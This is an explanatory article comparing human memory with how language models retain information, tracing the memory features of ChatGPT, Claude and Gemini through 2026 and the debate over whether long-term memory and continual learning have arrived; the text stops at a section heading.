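# Long-Term Memory in AI Assistants as a Capability Milestone

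## What memory means in people and in language models

Early versions of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini started every conversation from nothing. Since 2024 the three companies have added features that carry information from one conversation to the next, and they call these features memory. Sceptics of near-term human-level AI had named long-term memory as something AI assistants lack, so the releases matter for forecasts of when it will arrive. But the word "memory" covers several abilities in people and several mechanisms in the language models at the core of these assistants, and some of the disagreement comes from people matching the abilities to the mechanisms differently.

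### Memory in people

*Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) describes memory as "the transmission of information across time". Psychologists usually divide memory in the brain by how long it lasts. Working memory holds what a person has in mind right now, such as a phone number they are about to dial. It has room for about four chunks, which are groups of items that the person treats as one (an older and more famous estimate was seven). Without rehearsal, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds. Anything a person recalls after that comes from long-term memory, which appears to have no practical capacity limit.

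Working memory and long-term memory are hard to separate. Some psychologists treat working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory. Existing knowledge also affects how much working memory can hold. A historian can remember 1-9-4-5 as one date, while a small child has to remember four separate digits.

Long-term memory itself comes in several kinds, and three of them matter here.

- Episodic memory is memory for events, with their time and place: the argument with a supplier last Tuesday, in the car park, in the rain.
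- Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and concepts, whatever the occasion of learning them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France and have no idea when they found out.
- Procedural memory is memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle. It builds up over many trials, shows itself in action and, as *Mathematical modeling of human memory* points out, is difficult to put into words. A good cyclist cannot write a page of instructions that lets a beginner ride away.

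A memory also has a history. Encoding turns an experience into a form that the brain can store, and attention, emotion and repetition all affect how well it goes. Consolidation then stabilises the new memory and ties it in with older ones, partly during sleep, according to the review *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory*. Along the way the memory can change its kind. Semantic memories often begin as episodes and gradually shed their time and place, a process for which *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* has the word "semantised". Ten separate quarrels about late deliveries become the knowledge that this supplier is always late. (One influential theory, complementary learning systems, attributes this to a division of labour between a fast store for single episodes and a slow learner of general structure.)

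*The neurobiological foundation of memory retrieval* (Frankland, Josselyn and Köhler, 2019) describes retrieval, the process of bringing a memory back, as an interaction between a cue and a stored trace. An intact trace can therefore be useless without the right cue. Psychologists can measure retrieval by the share of the original material that is recalled, or by the share of the recalled material that is correct. A person or a machine can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

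Much forgetting is useful. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* gathers evidence that brains could keep far more episodes than they do. Researchers have prevented forgetting in animals by interfering with the cellular mechanisms behind it, and people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who remember almost everything that has happened to them, describe the condition as a drawback. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* suggests that forgetting may help because a memory that has lost the details of one situation applies more easily to others. Forgetting also removes outdated information.

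### Memory in language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the run and repeats the calculation. Two things go into that calculation: the text so far, or context, *c*, and the weights, *θ*, which are the numbers inside the model, often hundreds of billions of them. In symbols, the model computes

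P(next token | *c*, *θ*)

and no other record of the past enters into it. Whatever an assistant carries over from last week must therefore sit, at the moment of answering, either in the context or in the weights.

During pretraining, the developer adjusts a language model's weights step by step until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Anthropic explains that later rounds of training make the model good at answering questions and following instructions. Facts get into the weights as a side effect of learning to predict, and are usually called parametric memory, as in Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*. For example, a model can complete "the capital of France is" with nothing else about France in its context.

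Once a company deploys a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so conversations don't change them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "amnesia". The closest human parallel is anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep much of what they knew before their injury but cannot store anything new in long-term memory.

The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. In *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, Anthropic compares it to working memory and gives a size of one million tokens for most of its current models, enough for several long novels. The comparison is fair because both hold the material in current use. It is misleading about scale, since a person's working memory holds only four chunks, and about time, since tokens do not fade after 20 seconds as those chunks do. However,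 a model's accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

Text in the context window can change how a model performs a task as well as which facts it can state. If a user pastes in three invoices in a house style and asks for another, the model will probably write it in the same style, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts as long as the examples stay in the window.

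Long sessions eventually fill the model's context window. Some chat applications then drop the oldest text. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the session with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In OpenAI's version for developers, the summary is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so users can't check what it contains.

Developers can also save text, such as old conversations or a company handbook, in a retrieval store outside the model. A search then fetches passages from the store and places them in the context window. This technique, commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), widens the range of text that can reach the context window without changing the model's weights.

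Changing the weights takes more training. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines fine-tuning as further training of a pretrained model, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. Cloudflare, a company that hosts models, describes it as adjusting only a small number of parameters. These parameters form an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and the original weights stay fixed. For a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapter consists of two thin tables, *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *k* columns), and the model computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, *W* has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, or one for every 256 in *W*. Adapters are small enough that a company could keep one for each customer and load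 it when that customer logs in.

### One remark in four places

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small export firm is drafting letters with an assistant and types, in passing, "our invoices always go out in euros." That remark could end up in four places.

**The current context** holds the remark while the conversation lasts, so an invoice drafted ten minutes later comes out in euros. When the session ends, the assistant loses everything in that context and starts the next conversation as if it had never dealt with the firm.

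The remark may not last even that long. An application that drops the oldest text first can lose it during a long afternoon, and one that compacts the conversation keeps it only if the summary does. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a passage of documentation saying that compaction kept the user's messages word for word and compressed the assistant's replies and tool results into a single encrypted item. Under that rule, the typed remark survives, but the same fact might be lost if the assistant had read it in a spreadsheet. In its current guide, OpenAI says only that the compacted window can include some retained items.

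An assistant can save a note, such as "Company invoices in euros", which the software puts into the context window of later conversations. The note remains after the session ends, but everything it left out is lost: that the bookkeeper was talking about export customers, that this was in March, and that a colleague was arguing for dollars. If the rule had an unspoken exception for one client in Zurich, nobody will be able to recover it from the note.

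The amount of notes an assistant can load at once is also limited. Anthropic says Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, keeps notes from earlier sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of a new one. A line about euros further down the file stays on the disk but has no effect until the assistant opens the file and reads that far.

With a searchable transcript, the company keeps the whole conversation and lets the assistant search it. No words are lost when the session ends, so the Zurich exception is still there if anyone mentioned it. But the remark about euros is no longer in the context. When the bookkeeper types "bill the Lyon customer for the March delivery" next month, that remark can affect the invoice only if a search runs and finds it. A search for exact words could miss it, because it contains neither "bill" nor "Lyon".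 Searching by meaning helps with this mismatch, but the assistant still has to search.

Finley makes a similar point about people's notebooks, which he classes as external memory. To use a notebook, its owner has to remember that the information exists and where it is, and then understand it when they find it. A transcript also keeps information that is no longer true. If the firm switches to dollars in May, the transcript will contain both the old currency and the new one, and the assistant has to use the later one.

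**The weights.** Somebody could train the model on the remark, either by updating its main weights or by training an adapter for this firm. If the training works, the model will keep what it learned after the session ends and write invoices in euros even when nothing in the context mentions currency. It will likely lose the exact wording, the date and the speaker, much as most people have forgotten the lesson in which they learned about Paris. Nobody can look up the remark in the weights and read it, or simply delete it when the firm changes currency. Training a network on new material alone can also damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic interference. Normally the weights are fixed, so a conversation doesn't trigger this training and the remark never reaches them.

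### Continual learning

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, without loss of earlier abilities. "During use" excludes the training that a company does before release. "Lasting" excludes in-context learning that is lost when the context window is cleared, although this would be a matter of degree in a session that ran for months. The condition about earlier abilities excludes a system that gets worse at French as it learns a firm's accounts. It would be unreasonable to apply that condition too strictly, because people also get worse at skills they don't use, and we still consider them able to learn.

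Continual learning is more than remembering facts. A bookkeeper in her third year knows more about the firm than she did in her first week, but she is also better at the job. She notices when a customer is likely to dispute an invoice, even if the customer is new, and she could not write down all the signs she relies on. An assistant that remembers the remark about euros has gained one fact. It will use the right currency on its two-hundredth invoice, which may otherwise be no better than its first. It would be learning continually only if its work on the earlier 199 invoices made it better at handling an unfamiliar one.

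The definition doesn't require the improvement to be in the weights. It might come from a file of lessons that the assistant rewrites after every job, or from changes to the assistant's tools. It is harder to say how much of a skill can be written in a file, since people find it so difficult to put their own procedural memory into words.

### The question for forecasters

Anyone who has named long-term memory as the missing piece has made it a milestone, a capability named in advance whose arrival should change a forecast. Whether today's memory features meet that milestone, and so whether a release should change the forecast, depends on what the forecaster meant by long-term memory. A one-line note is enough if the forecaster meant that an assistant would have today's remark about euros available next week, but not if the forecaster meant the memory the bookkeeper has in the third year.

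There are three main views of long-term memory in language models. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that it is still missing, and that large context windows and retrieval are workarounds that hide the gap. Others hold that notes, retrieval and long context can together do what people need long-term memory for, even if the model's weights never change. A third view is that memory is arriving gradually, so each release calls for some revision of forecasts, with the size of the revision depending on what the new feature can do.

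## What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember, and how

In almost all the memory features that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released, software saves text outside the model and later puts some of it into the context window of a new conversation. The model's weights don't change, so a returning user gets answers from the same model as a new user, but with different text in its context window.

The products differ in what causes them to save something, whether they ever rewrite it, and how much of it users can see and correct. The companies describe them mostly in announcements and help pages that leave out much of the design, so outsiders have to infer part of it from what users can see, edit and delete.

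### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). The company now dates the launch to April 2024, and it made the feature generally available to free accounts that September.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory kept a list of short facts about the user, called saved memories. Users could ask ChatGPT to save a fact ("remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July"), or ChatGPT could add one unprompted. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card.

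ChatGPT seems to have been unreliable at saving memories without being asked. OpenAI admits in *Dreaming*, the announcement of its June 2026 system, that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request. It compares the old ChatGPT to a person who takes a few notes and forgets everything else. ChatGPT also wrote entries only during the conversation, so no later process went back for what it had missed. If a bookkeeper typed "our invoices always go out in euros" in passing, ChatGPT might well not have saved it.

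Users could read the list in the settings, delete entries, or tell ChatGPT to forget something. From September 2024, ChatGPT notified them whenever it updated a memory. The list was separate from the chats, so deleting a chat did not delete a memory that came from it.

OpenAI has not published exactly how the list reaches the model. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always keep in mind. This suggests that the software puts the list, or the most important part of it, into the context window of every conversation.

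Saving a memory does not change the model's weights. When a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on, OpenAI may use a person's chats and memories to train its models. That training changes a model that all users share, and ChatGPT doesn't need it to recall a particular user's travel plans. Someone who turns the setting off keeps their memories.

The main weakness of the list was that entries stayed as ChatGPT first wrote them. In August, an entry about travelling to Singapore in July would still describe the trip as a plan. An entry with no date could do more harm. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight", flies home to California, and later asks for takeaway that is still open. It is 2:19 on Saturday afternoon in California, but ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends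 McDonald's delivery and a 24-hour prata restaurant.

### Chat history and the first dreaming

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first. OpenAI called it "chat history" and described its contents as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past chats. The company did not explain until 2026 that this was the first version of dreaming, a background process that goes through old conversations and rewrites the stored memory.

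As a result, users no longer had to say "remember this". If a user mentioned the Singapore trip while asking about luggage, the background process could pick it up afterwards. It could also infer from a later chat about a broken boiler at home that the user was back. OpenAI has not said how often the process ran or how it chose what to keep.

Saved memories continued alongside the new feature and had a separate switch. A saved memory stayed the same until someone edited or deleted it, while information from chat history could change as ChatGPT updated what it treated as useful. ChatGPT could therefore have an old saved memory about a coming trip and newer information from chat history that the trip was over. OpenAI says the first version of dreaming made up for some of the outdated saved memories but "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system".

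Free users got a lighter version on 3 June 2025, which used their recent conversations for what OpenAI called short-term continuity.

Chat history was harder to inspect than the list. People could turn it off or ask ChatGPT what it remembered about them, but the answer was generated text and might be incomplete. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reported a complaint from Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models. Willison tries a lot of silly prompts, and he didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect the answers he got at work. Axios calls this context collapse, the mixing of information from parts of life that people keep apart.

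Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalisation team, told Axios that users could delete any memory in the settings, delete the chat it came from, or tell ChatGPT what to remember. But deletion is a poor remedy for Willison's problem, because the memory about the dogs is true and he might want it the next time he generates silly pictures. He wants ChatGPT to leave it out when he is working.

Project-only memory lets ChatGPT use other conversations in the same project but nothing from outside it, and keeps the project's contents out of other chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), users have been able to switch an existing project to this setting since 14 August 2026. The user still has to decide in advance which conversations belong together.

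### The dreaming system of June 2026

OpenAI began releasing a new memory system to Plus and Pro users in the United States on 4 June 2026 and later extended it to more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. The company calls the 2025 system Dreaming V0 and the new one Dreaming V3. Its announcement doesn't describe any versions in between.

Dreaming, which had supplemented the list of saved memories, now became the basis of the whole system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT derives the profile from conversations and updates it in the background. This process consolidates many separate chats into a general account of the person. The name "dreaming" fits because brains do part of their consolidation during sleep, although OpenAI's process edits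 a document instead of changing connections as a brain does.

Besides chats, the system can draw on saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it made dreaming practical to offer to free users by cutting the computing needed by a factor of about five.

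OpenAI says dreaming prepares a "memory state" that supplies context to new conversations. It also says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer, and does not search a user's history for every response. This most likely means the model gets some standing text about the user and can fetch more when it needs to. OpenAI does not disclose how context is selected, how long the standing text is or how often the process rewrites it. The description implies that the model's weights stay fixed, although OpenAI does not say so outright on the help page.

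ChatGPT users can read a memory summary, type corrections into it, or highlight a passage and mark it "Don't mention this again". A separate feature, Sources, can show below an answer which past chat, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI released Sources earlier, alongside its GPT-5.5 Instant model, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

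OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. A user can therefore correct mistakes they find in the summary, but can't conclude from it that ChatGPT has no other information about them.

Deleting a fact has also become more work. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the source in place. To remove a fact fully, the user has to delete it from the summary and from saved memories, delete the chats and files that contain it, and disconnect any app that holds it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

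Some people preferred the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user explains that they had treated saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. Someone who has saved the sentence "write all dates as day-month-year" knows exactly what ChatGPT has stored, but they can't be sure what a profile contains when a background process keeps rewriting it. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list.

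The rewriting keeps memories current. When the user's trip to Singapore ends, the process puts the memory of the July plan into the past tense and adds the year. When the user then asks for takeaway, ChatGPT starts from their home near Portola Valley, California, and suggests a nearby tavern that is open until 9:30 that evening.

Updating the memory to say that the user went to Singapore assumes that the trip took place. If the employer cancelled it and the user never told ChatGPT, the new memory would be false, whereas the old one recorded a real plan.

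OpenAI uses the same trip to show how ChatGPT applies preferences. Without memory, ChatGPT plans three days around the Merlion, Chinatown, food courts and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it uses stored details about the user, who likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. It suggests a bird park and a night safari, advises against Sentosa, and mentions that the user dislikes cramped solo seating. The second plan is clearly better for this person. However, OpenAI compares the new system with having no memory, so the example does not show how much better the new system is than the one from 2025.

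### OpenAI's own evaluations

OpenAI published scores comparing the three generations of ChatGPT's memory for Plus and Pro users on three tests. Press reports leave out the 2024 score for staying current.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
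| Staying current | Not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The factual recall test uses prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only if it knows something about the user. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT succeeds if it correctly uses what the diver said in earlier chats about the camera, its housing and the flashes.

The preference test measures whether ChatGPT applies what it has remembered about a user. If a vegetarian asks for help preparing meals, the suggestions should be vegetarian, even though the request doesn't mention diet. Preferences here include direct instructions ("don't bring up Stan again") and facts with obvious implications, such as living near San Francisco.

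The test of staying current uses prompts whose right answer has changed over time, as with the takeaway. ChatGPT improved by 22.9 percentage points on this test between 2025 and 2026, more than on the other two, but it still fails about a quarter of the time.

Scores on factual recall and preferences rose by more points between 2024 and 2025 than between 2025 and 2026. The later improvement looks larger when measured by failure rate, which nearly halved between 2025 and 2026 on both factual recall (from 32.1% to 17.2%) and staying current (from 47.8% to 24.9%).

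Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes these figures as coming from internal evaluations, and no outsider has checked them. The text of OpenAI's announcement omits the number of prompts, who or what graded the answers, and whether the same language model produced the answers for all three generations. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and a better model would probably make better use of the same notes, so some of the gain may not come from dreaming.

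The tests also cover only part of what people mean by long-term memory. They measure whether ChatGPT can use a fact or preference from an earlier conversation and account for the time that has passed since, but not whether it gets better at a job by doing it repeatedly.

### Claude: searches, summaries and files

Anthropic has added several kinds of memory to Claude, and they differ mainly in who does the writing.

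Anthropic introduced past-chat search in August 2025. When a user refers to an earlier conversation, Claude can search the old transcripts and bring the relevant passages into its context window. This keeps the original wording because Claude writes nothing new, but like any search, it works only if it finds the passage.

Memory summaries followed in September 2025, first for companies and then for individual subscribers. A background process condenses a user's chats into a summary, which Claude receives at the start of later conversations. Users can read and edit the summary. Claude keeps a separate summary for each project, which helps keep one client's information out of another client's work.

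For developers, Anthropic released a memory tool in the same month. Here Claude does the writing itself, in the middle of a task. It can create, read, edit and delete files in a folder that the developer's own software maintains, and it can open those files again in a later session. The developer can therefore inspect everything that Claude has stored. (Claude Code's notes, which load at the start of each session, work on a similar principle.)

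None of these features changes Claude's weights.

Anthropic added dreaming to Claude in 2026, about a month before OpenAI published its own use of the word. The feature is part of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. On 6 May, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the announcement from Anthropic's developer conference, although Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) is dated 19 May. Anthropic released dreaming as a research preview, so developers had to request access.

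The agents already had memory stores, where each could record what it learned as it worked. Dreaming runs on a schedule between sessions. It reads past sessions and the stores, looks for patterns, and reorganises the stored memories. The developer can let it update them automatically or have a person review the changes first. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, can correct the profile only after the process has written it.

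Anthropic says dreaming can find patterns that a single agent would miss, such as recurring mistakes and preferences that a team shares. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has ten agents processing invoices, and each fails once on an invoice from the same supplier because the supplier's PDFs show the total as an image. Each session contains only one failure, but a process that reads all ten can identify the supplier as the cause and write a note telling agents to read its invoices as images. All ten agents can start with that note the next day.

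Anthropic's process differs from compaction, which, as SiliconANGLE points out, shortens a single conversation for a single agent. It also differs from OpenAI's dreaming, which mainly builds up a picture of the user, because it is meant mainly to record how to do the work. Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers, says its agents now remember workarounds for particular file types and complete more tasks as a result. Because such notes could help an agent do a job better, this release is more relevant to continual learning than storing more personal details about the user would be. However, only the stored memory changes, and the model's weights stay the same.

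### Gemini: memory from existing records

Google's first memory features for Gemini resembled OpenAI's. In November 2024, Google gave paying users a page where they could save facts and preferences for Gemini to use in later chats. In February 2025, Gemini began to draw on these users' past conversations.

Personal Intelligence, a more ambitious feature, draws on data from the user's other Google apps, such as Gmail and Google Photos. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced it on 14 January as a test version for subscribers in the United States. Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing his tyre size or number plate. Gemini recommended tyres based on his family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it found in Google Photos. It read the number plate from another photo and found the exact version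 of his van in Gmail.

Nobody had told Gemini to remember any of this, and it didn't need to save a memory first, because Woodward's emails and photos were already on Google's servers. The difficulty is choosing which of them to give the model. According to *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical paper on the system (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 has a context window of one million tokens, and a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. If they came to 100 million tokens, for example, the window could hold only 1% of them.

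Google calls its method context packing. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip, the model works out what information it needs and runs searches, first for the hotel booking and flight times in recent emails, then for signs of what the user enjoys, such as past restaurant reservations. The searches can match by meaning as well as by exact words. The system then condenses the results to fit in the context window, and the model uses them to write its recommendations. Venkatachary does not explain how the system ranks emails or decides what to leave out.

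The weights don't store the user's records. Woodward writes that Google does not train Gemini directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or Photos library. It does train on some prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. In his example, Google wants the model to learn how to find a number plate when somebody asks for one, rather than to learn his number plate. The technical paper's list of training material also includes summaries, excerpts and inferences the system used to answer. So an excerpt from an email could end up in training even though the inbox as a whole does not.

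Personal Intelligence is off by default. Users choose which apps to connect, can ask where an answer came from, and can regenerate a reply without personal information. The system gathers material anew for each question, so users have no single profile to check.

Google is unusually frank about Gemini's errors. Woodward warns of "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated things. For example, it may fill an Australia itinerary with coffee shops because the user likes them, or suggest only running socks when asked about socks because the user has a marathon coming up. In both cases, Gemini recalls a true fact but gives it too much weight.

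In other cases the records themselves are misleading. Hundreds of photos at a golf course suggest that a man loves golf, when he is there because his son plays. Heavy metal tickets may have been a birthday present for a brother. Venkatachary adds that Gemini often assumes that users kept what they bought and attended what they booked. It may recommend the second book in a series to someone who returned the first one the next day.

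Gemini also has trouble with time. It may treat an upcoming deadline as past, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Corrections do not always last. A user who says "I don't usually eat steak" may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Venkatachary gives no rates for these errors, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's scores.

### ChatGPT since June 2026

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, an optional feature of ChatGPT's Mac app that records a user's activity in selected apps and websites. It logs events such as interactions with an app, but doesn't take screenshots or record sound. ChatGPT can refer to this record, so users don't have to explain what they were doing. Users can inspect the record and delete items from it. Two weeks later, OpenAI let users make existing memories available in temporary chats, which don't create new ones.

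The larger change came on 29 September, when OpenAI announced dots in *Introducing dots*. Dots are agents that run continuously and keep working on a user's projects between conversations. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was making them available to Plus subscribers worldwide. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The Japanese version of the launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says dots learn continuously from feedback.

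That sounds like continual learning, but OpenAI has not disclosed what form the learning takes. The limits on deletion may be a clue. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that people can ask a dot not to use certain information but cannot delete individual memories. They can clear what a dot has retained only by deleting the whole dot, which leaves ChatGPT's own memories in place.

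The restriction on removing single items is more likely to arise because a dot keeps its memory in running notes and working files, with one fact spread over many of them, than because it keeps its memory in its weights. Storing memory in weights would also make removing one item difficult, but companies normally keep a deployed model's weights fixed, and OpenAI has not announced a departure from this.

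### The releases in order

| Date | Product | What is stored | Who writes it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (test), April 2024 (launch) | ChatGPT saved memories | Short facts about the user | ChatGPT, during a conversation, usually on request | No |
| November 2024 | Gemini saved information | Facts and preferences | The user, or Gemini on request | No |
| February 2025 | Gemini past chats | Earlier conversations | Nobody; the conversations already exist | No |
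| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT chat history (first dreaming) | Insights from past chats, alongside saved memories | A background process | No, by OpenAI's description |
| August 2025 | Claude search of past chats | Earlier conversations | Nobody; the conversations already exist | No |
| September 2025 | Claude memory summaries | A summary of the user's chats | A background process; the user can edit it | No |
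| September 2025 | Claude memory tool for developers | Files in a folder that the developer controls | Claude, during a task | No |
| 14 January 2026 | Gemini Personal Intelligence | Emails, photos and other records in the user's Google apps | Nobody; the records already exist | No; Google separately trains on some prompts, responses and excerpts |
| 6 May 2026 | Dreaming for Claude Managed Agents | Lessons and patterns from many sessions | A scheduled process; the developer can review changes | No |
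| 4 June 2026 | ChatGPT's new dreaming system | A prose profile of the user, plus material from chats, files and apps | A background process; the user can correct the summary | No, by OpenAI's description |
| 13 August 2026 | ChatGPT Computer History | A log of activity in selected apps and websites | The Mac app | No, by OpenAI's description |
| 29 September 2026 | ChatGPT dots | Context from ChatGPT's memory and what the dot learns about the user | The dot; details not disclosed | Not disclosed; probably not |

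## The case that long-term memory is still missing

As far as outsiders can tell, the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't change the model's weights. Some sceptics conclude that long-term memory hasn't arrived. Some of them mean that models don't get better at a job by doing it, and others mean that a model can't store anything new after training.

### Practice without improvement

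Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the complaint about practice in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying automatic transcripts, picking out clips to post, and drafting essays with him one passage at a time. Models ought to be good at these tasks, which are short, self-contained, and involve only text, but Patel rated their performance five out of ten.

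A new human editor might also start at five. But Patel's editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, while the models stayed where they had started. He could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, but this helped far less than experience helped his editors. He still hires a person to do the transcripts, although he thinks Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus is technically able to do them.

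Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of children who each get one attempt. When the first child makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next child reads the notes and tries to play a Charlie Parker tune straight away. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the child after him. Each new session with a model is like a new child with these notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, because a player learns by blowing, listening and adjusting.

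The saxophone comparison works best for skills that the model doesn't have. An accomplished saxophonist can follow an instruction like "less vibrato, and come in later" at once, and a language model is already an accomplished writer. Good notes might have helped Patel's models a lot if they mainly lacked knowledge of his taste, but would have helped much less if they lacked the judgement that an editor builds up over months. Patel's experience doesn't show which they lacked.

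He accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad. After about four paragraphs, he throws a suggestion away, writes the paragraph himself and shows the model what he wanted. Its next suggestion can then be good, but the model loses what it learned about his style when the session ends.

Patel wrote this in June 2025, before Claude had any memory of past chats. An assistant could now save a note about his style, but he had already considered a similar approach. Claude Code compacts long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Without the reason, the code presumably looked like something to clean up. He expects text summaries to lose even more in jobs outside software, where less of the work is written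 down.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does change the weights. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Patel objects that somebody has to build a practice environment with its own scoring for each part of a job, which nobody had to do for his editors. A smarter model might set its own exercises, but he thinks this would be very hard to get right.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply published with the essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that no company had yet made this into an easy product. If Greenblatt is right, Patel lacked a suitable product, and his hundred hours are weak evidence of what models could learn. The essay is also one person's account of models from the first half of 2025 and includes no measured comparison.

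Patel cares about this problem partly because solving it would let copies of one model do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, which human employees can't do. He also expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning before anything that learns like a person.

### A score of zero

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. To measure it, they score AI models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored 0.

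The storage test has three parts: associative memory (4%), meaningful memory (3%) and verbatim memory (3%). Hendrycks and colleagues divide them further and give example questions.

| Part | What the test covers | Share of total score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Links between text, images and sound | 2% | Put names to faces or voices |
| Associative | Preferences and corrections | 1% | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
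| Associative | Procedures | 1% | Clean a dataset by a method that the user taught earlier |
| Meaningful | Stories | 1% | Explain the plot and motives of a 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Films | 1% | Explain the characters' motives in a film |
| Meaningful | Events and their context | 1% | Say which of two subjects the user raised first |
| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1% | Repeat a phone number or a limerick exactly |
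| Verbatim | Sets | 1% | Name the items in a list of 10 to 20 words |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1% | Redraw a circuit diagram |

In most of the examples, the AI has to answer after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. Some would be easy for people, such as recalling the plot of a film they saw at the weekend, but others, such as the word list, would be hard. To pass that test, the AI must name at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers must be on the list. Few adults could do that with 20 words they had seen two days earlier.

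A perfect score on storage would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57% to 67%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because an AI could score 90% overall with a zero on storage, which would leave it with a disabling form of amnesia.

The test hardly addresses Patel's complaint. Nearly all the examples measure whether the AI retained something, and none measures whether it does a job better after months of practice. The closest is the dataset-cleaning procedure, but an AI passes by following the steps the user taught it. An assistant could score the full 10% and still not improve beyond five out of ten as Patel's editor.

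*Continual Learning*, a blog post about the definition, draws much the same distinction between storing experiences and learning from them. One of its examples is a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. Good storage would let the robot remember, but if it also learned from the experience, it might notice that the fern by the radiator dries out sooner than the other plants and start checking warm spots in every room.

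### What the test allowed

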